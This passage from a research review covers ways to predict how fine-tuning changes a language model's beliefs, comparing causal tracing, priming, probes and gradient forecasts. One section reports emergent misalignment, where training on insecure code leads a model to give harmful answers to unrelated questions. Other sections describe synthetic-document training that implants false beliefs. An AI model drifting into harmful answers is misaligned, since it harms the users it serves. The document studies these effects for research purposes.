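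1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save the activations. In their example, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.

If the probability recovers, the restored activations carried information about the answer. The tracing effect is the share of the loss that comes back:

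tracing effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy).

If restoring some activations raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the layer's score.

They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes the weights in one layer to make a chosen false answer more probable. They measured success with the rewrite score,

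rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

Across 652 facts that GPT-J already recalled correctly, the tracing effect barely predicted which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

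Those percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the failures at that one layer, and little was left for any other predictor to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more certain of it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for other predictors to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

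Tracing worked best when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, a task that copies the conditions of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even on this task, tracing added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one place can override what the model stores in another.

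The finding, from 2023, covers short factual prompts in English and two models, neither larger than GPT-J. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) later compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit. For facts about athletes, editing the parts that causal tracing picked out removed the old answers, but editing parts chosen by hand did the least damage to the model's other abilities. On the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, the methods barely differed in their effect on a general knowledge test. Knowing where a model processes a fact may therefore help limit side effects, at least for some facts. That doesn't conflict with the earlier result, which concerned whether the edit succeeds.

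### How surprising the new text is

A tester who can see only the model's output probabilities can still predict one kind of side effect of training, which Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on short texts, such as one claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. When a trained model was then asked about the colour of polluted water, it answered that it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion.

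They wrote 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, with 110 texts for each keyword, ranging from plain facts to random strings of words. They trained on one text at a time, putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. The priming score is the average, over unrelated prompts on the same theme, of

P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword).

A score of 100 could mean that an answer's probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, in which case the answer would still be rare, so a tester should report the probabilities as well as the ratio.

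The best predictor among the eight measurements taken before training was the probability the model assigned to the keyword at its place in the text. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that threshold. The pattern held for each keyword and in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts, so differences in how common the keywords are can't explain the pattern. Three presentations of a text, with 20 batches between them, were enough for it to appear.

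The size of the first training step doesn't explain it either. With the usual loss, the push on the keyword's own score is proportional to 1 − p. That is 0.9 for a keyword with probability 0.1 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001, so the two pushes are almost equal. But the less likely keyword needs a larger total change. Reaching a probability of 0.9 takes a rise in log-odds of 4.4 from 0.1 and 13.7 from 0.00001. If the spill grew with this distance, memorisation and priming should rise together. They did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

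They have some evidence that the keyword's probability itself affects priming. For the 48 texts that caused the most priming, they wrote longer versions that led up to the surprising keyword through intermediate ideas. This made the keyword much more probable, and the priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, while the models still learned the original text. The longer versions differed in other ways too, but in PaLM 2 neither rewording the text nor adding its logical consequences reduced priming as much.

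The forecast also depends on the training method. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of weight updates, priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96% with little loss of memorisation. The predictive relationship was much weaker when they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

For the cake claim, a tester could measure the probability that the untouched model assigns to "450" where it appears in the planned training documents. If that probability is below one in a thousand, the tester should check whether the fine-tuned model starts recommending 450°F for custard. Neither step would show whether the model had stopped believing that cakes should be baked at 350°F.

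### How strongly the model held the belief

A small experiment, the source of the earlier example about a new planet and astronomy textbooks, tested whether a model resists training more when it starts out confident. It used synthetic document fine-tuning to train two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on three very implausible claims. A truth probe at the middle layer gave a probability for each claim before and after training. The probe also scored 20 statements that each claim should make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements.

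| Claim in the documents | Model | Claim before | Change in claim | Average change in statements it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic that varies by location | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

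Neighbouring beliefs shifted in the expected direction in all three of the smaller model's runs, but clearly in only one of the larger model's runs. The smaller model also changed its scores for unrelated statements, so some of its shift was not specific to neighbouring beliefs.

Neighbouring beliefs that started with high confidence, at a probability near 0 or 1, moved more than those in the middle. The rank correlation between the starting probability and the shift was −0.67 for the supported statements and −0.39 for their negations.

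Two more mundane effects could explain this. The shift is the second reading minus the first, so a first reading that is too high by chance will tend to produce a fall. Training also moved the probe's scores for truths and falsehoods closer together in general. In the 8B model, the average gap between obvious truths and obvious falsehoods shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and even training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. This narrowing moves extreme scores the most. Both effects should also have appeared in the unrelated statements, but those showed no systematic trend, so the two effects may not be the full explanation.

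For the main claims, the size of the shift shows no simple relation to starting credence. The largest of the six shifts, about 3.2 in log-odds, started from a credence of 0.40, and the smallest, about 1.0, started from 0.85. The number of training documents also differed between claims. Slocum and colleagues tested more claims on a larger model and found the most implausible ones hardest to implant. Six training runs are too few to show whether starting credence predicts resistance, and the 240 readings of related statements add less evidence than 240 independent readings would, because they come from the same six runs.

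### How easily a probe can sort related facts

A probe is much better at predicting how far a new lesson will spread. Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran what amounts to a large version of the "marl" test in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model to say that Paris has the emblem "crab" in a fictional book, without mentioning continents. Then they asked about Munich, which they had left out of the training.

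Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could predict the continent from the model's activations at the place name. They split the places they would later use for fine-tuning into ten parts, trained the probe on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They chose the layer using further splits within the nine training parts, so the test places had no influence on any choice.

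They did this for 70 relations in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy for a relation correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how often the fine-tuned model labelled held-out subjects correctly. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how often the subjects appeared in pre-training text. A model can therefore recall a relation's facts well and still label held-out subjects poorly after fine-tuning.

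Each continent is assigned exactly one animal, so sorting places by animal is the same problem as sorting them by continent. The probe is also trained on the same places as the fine-tuned model, using the activations that fine-tuning starts from. These similarities help explain why the probe can predict the results of fine-tuning, and it is useful because it is small and takes little compute. It also helps predict mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, the probe was more likely than the original model's own answers to have ranked Asia highly.

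A tester could use this method to predict whether a lesson about a few cakes baked at 350°F will extend to other cakes baked at that temperature. It wouldn't predict whether the lesson can replace an old belief, because the models had no existing beliefs that contradicted the emblems in a fictional book.

### The direction of the first training step

Gradients use more of the model than a probe does, because they show how an output would respond to a small change in each weight. The earlier formula for a single step can therefore be used as a forecast. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied this idea to a case where narrow training has broad effects. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, but the effect is much weaker when the same code is presented as teaching material.

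For each test question, Nadaf defined a margin M, the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one of similar length. The forecast for that question is

R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L).

Here L is the loss on the planned training data, and u is the direction of Adam's first step, which depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient. Suppose a model has three weights, with ∇M = (2, −1, 0.5) and ∇L = (−3, 0.1, −4). Then u = (1, −1, 1) and R = 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the first step should raise the margin by about 0.00035.

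Nadaf computed R for 75 groups of questions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training, then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins at six checkpoints. The forecasts correlated with the actual changes at 0.77 to 0.80 up to step 375. But the slope relating the changes to R was already 1.57 millionths at step 20 and only 1.60 millionths at step 375. Most of the change that R predicted had therefore happened within 20 steps, and the later correlations mainly show that it lasted.

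The forecast also depends little on which training data is used. Across the groups of questions, the readings for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99, and they differed by about 7% of their shared level. The readings for an ordinary chat dataset pointed towards harmful answers slightly more than those for the insecure code did. Nadaf concludes that R mostly measures how easily each question's margin moves under any training. In freely written answers rated by a judge model, training on the educational code produced harmful answers at least as often as training on the insecure code (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

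The same thing could happen with beliefs. Suppose claim A has a reading of 10 for documents that contradict it and 9.5 for unrelated chat, while claim B has readings of 2 and 1.9. The tester would correctly predict that A will move more than B, but the readings for unrelated chat alone would have given the same prediction.

Gradients can also compare two facts with each other. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes an indicator called GradSim,

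GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y)),

to predict whether editing one fact will change another. For example, x might be Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship and y the language he speaks. A cosine near 1 means that a weight change that helps one answer should help the other. But the cosine leaves out the lengths of the gradients. In the earlier two-weight networks, it is 1 for any two positive inputs in both networks, yet one training step lowered the output by 0.02 in one and by 1 in the other. A tester who wants the size of a change needs the full dot product.

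*What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) studies the side effects of correcting a model's errors, using a setup that also suits belief tests. The experimenter fine-tunes the model to fix one error, records which previously correct answers become wrong, and repeats this for many errors. The experimenter then trains a separate model on these records to predict which answers a new correction will make wrong. This requires data from earlier training runs, but the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which property of the model matters.

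### The first steps of training

A tester can train a copy of the model for a short time to see how it starts to change. This is no longer a static reading, but 25 steps take far less compute than a full run. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, June 2026) compared three kinds of predictor. One used only information available before training, such as dataset statistics and how well the dataset suited the model. Another used only signals from early training, such as the loss curve, and the third combined both.

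They predicted final scores on tasks such as sentiment classification, arithmetic and summarisation, for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Early signals helped mainly on tasks like arithmetic, where the outcome takes a while to become clear. The information available beforehand was nearly enough for sentiment classification. Neither kind of information helped much where the labels or the scoring were very noisy. The paper shows this comparison only in a chart, so it's hard to say how large the gains were.

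Luo and colleagues describe the error of the best possible forecast after c steps as

error(c) = floor + K / c^α.

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. K sets the size of the reducible part, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks. Going from 25 to 100 steps divides the reducible part by 4 if α = 1, but only by about 1.4 if α = 0.25. A short trial run is therefore most useful when the floor is low and the outcome is still unclear before training.

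To estimate these quantities, they ran each task 1,500 times at each length and measured how much the results varied. They then sorted the tasks into types and checked how often a shorter trial assigned a task to the same type as the full analysis did.

| Steps in the trial run | Tasks given the same type | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 78% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.00 |
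| 200 | 90% | 1.71 |

These percentages measure agreement with the paper's own classification, not forecast accuracy. The types also depend on how quickly the variation shrank, which partly guarantees that early training is informative for the slow type. A tester with a new claim wouldn't know its type beforehand. And a score on an arithmetic test is very different from a belief about cakes, which might depend much less on the random order of the training data.

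### Why the results are compatible

Read quickly, these experiments seem to disagree about whether static readings can predict the effects of training. But they predict different outcomes.

| Measured beforehand | Outcome | Cases compared |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a fact in the activations | Success of an edit at a chosen layer | Facts |
| Probability of a keyword | Spill into unrelated prompts | Training texts |
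| Probe probability of a statement | Shift in that statement after training on a related claim | Statements |
| Probe accuracy for a relation | Spread of a new label to untrained subjects | Relations |
| First-step gradient | Change in preference between two answers | Questions |
| Dataset statistics and early training | Final score on a task | Tasks |

These methods also use different information. In the earlier formula, the change in an output is the product of the learning rate, the error on the training example, and the dot product between two gradients. Causal tracing measures neither the error nor the dot product, because it changes activations and doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in the weights. A keyword's probability gives the error and how far the model must move to remove it. Nadaf's reading uses the gradients directly.

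A probe's accuracy is related to the dot product because both depend on the model's activations. If an output is a weighted sum of activations, w·h(x), then its gradient with respect to w is h(x), and the dot product of the gradients for two inputs is h(x)·h(x′). When Paris and Munich have similar activations, a lesson about one carries over to the other through these weights. Fine-tuning also changes other weights, so this account is incomplete, but it helps explain why the arrangement of activations can predict how a lesson spreads even though the location of a fact doesn't predict whether an edit will succeed.

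A single fact could therefore show a large causal tracing effect at layer 18, be easier to edit at layer 6, and belong to a relation that a probe decodes accurately. None of these results measures how revisable the fact is in general.

### How to validate a predictor

A tester who wants to forecast which beliefs will resist correction could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the outcome and the training method first.** The outcome might be the change in a claim's log-odds after training on 10,000 contrary documents, using wordings that don't appear in them. The optimizer, learning rate and number of steps should be the same for every claim.
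2. **Choose claims from many topics.** Ten claims on each of 12 topics would give 120. At the price Slocum and colleagues paid, the documents would cost about $20 per claim, or $2,400 in total, before any training.
3. **Take and save every reading on the untouched model.** If the starting credence is one of the predictors, the tester should measure it with one set of wordings and use another set to calculate the shift. Otherwise, the same measurement error enters both numbers and creates a correlation between them.
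4. **Train a separate copy for each claim, with at least three random seeds.** A few more copies, trained on unrelated documents, will show how far each claim moves under any training. These copies can serve for all 120 claims.
5. **Hold out whole topics.** The tester fits the predictor on 11 topics, forecasts the twelfth, and repeats this for each topic. If cakes were in the fitting set and muffins in the test set, the predictor could succeed just by recognising baking. Any choice of layer or settings has to happen within the 11 topics, as in the nested splits that Mehri and Schütze used.
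6. **Compare the forecast with simple baselines.** These should include the average shift in the other topics, the starting log-odds, the shift under unrelated training and a forecast from a 25-step trial run.

The score should reflect the size of the errors. One suitable measure is

skill = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast) / (sum of squared errors of the baseline).

Suppose four held-out claims shift by 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the baseline forecasts 3 for each. Its squared errors add up to 10. A predictor that forecasts 2, 2, 3 and 5 has squared errors totaling 2, so its skill is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Forecasts of 10, 20, 40 and 50 would correlate perfectly with the true shifts, but their skill would be about −372. Correlation is enough for choosing which claims to correct first, but not for deciding how much training each will need.

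Several seeds are necessary because training runs vary partly by chance, which no reading of the untouched model can predict. If the true average shift has a variance of 4 across claims, and the choice of seed adds a variance of 1, even a perfect predictor can explain only 4/5, or 80%, of the variation in single runs. Averaging three runs for each claim raises the limit to 4/(4 + 1/3), or about 92%. Without an estimate of this limit, a tester might blame the predictor for noise in the training.

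Claims on the same topic tend to move together, so the tester should compute the margin of error by resampling the 12 topics, not the 120 claims. The tester should then repeat the forecast with a different learning rate and on a second model. Discarding the largest weight updates in PaLM 2 showed how much the result of training on the same text can depend on the training method.
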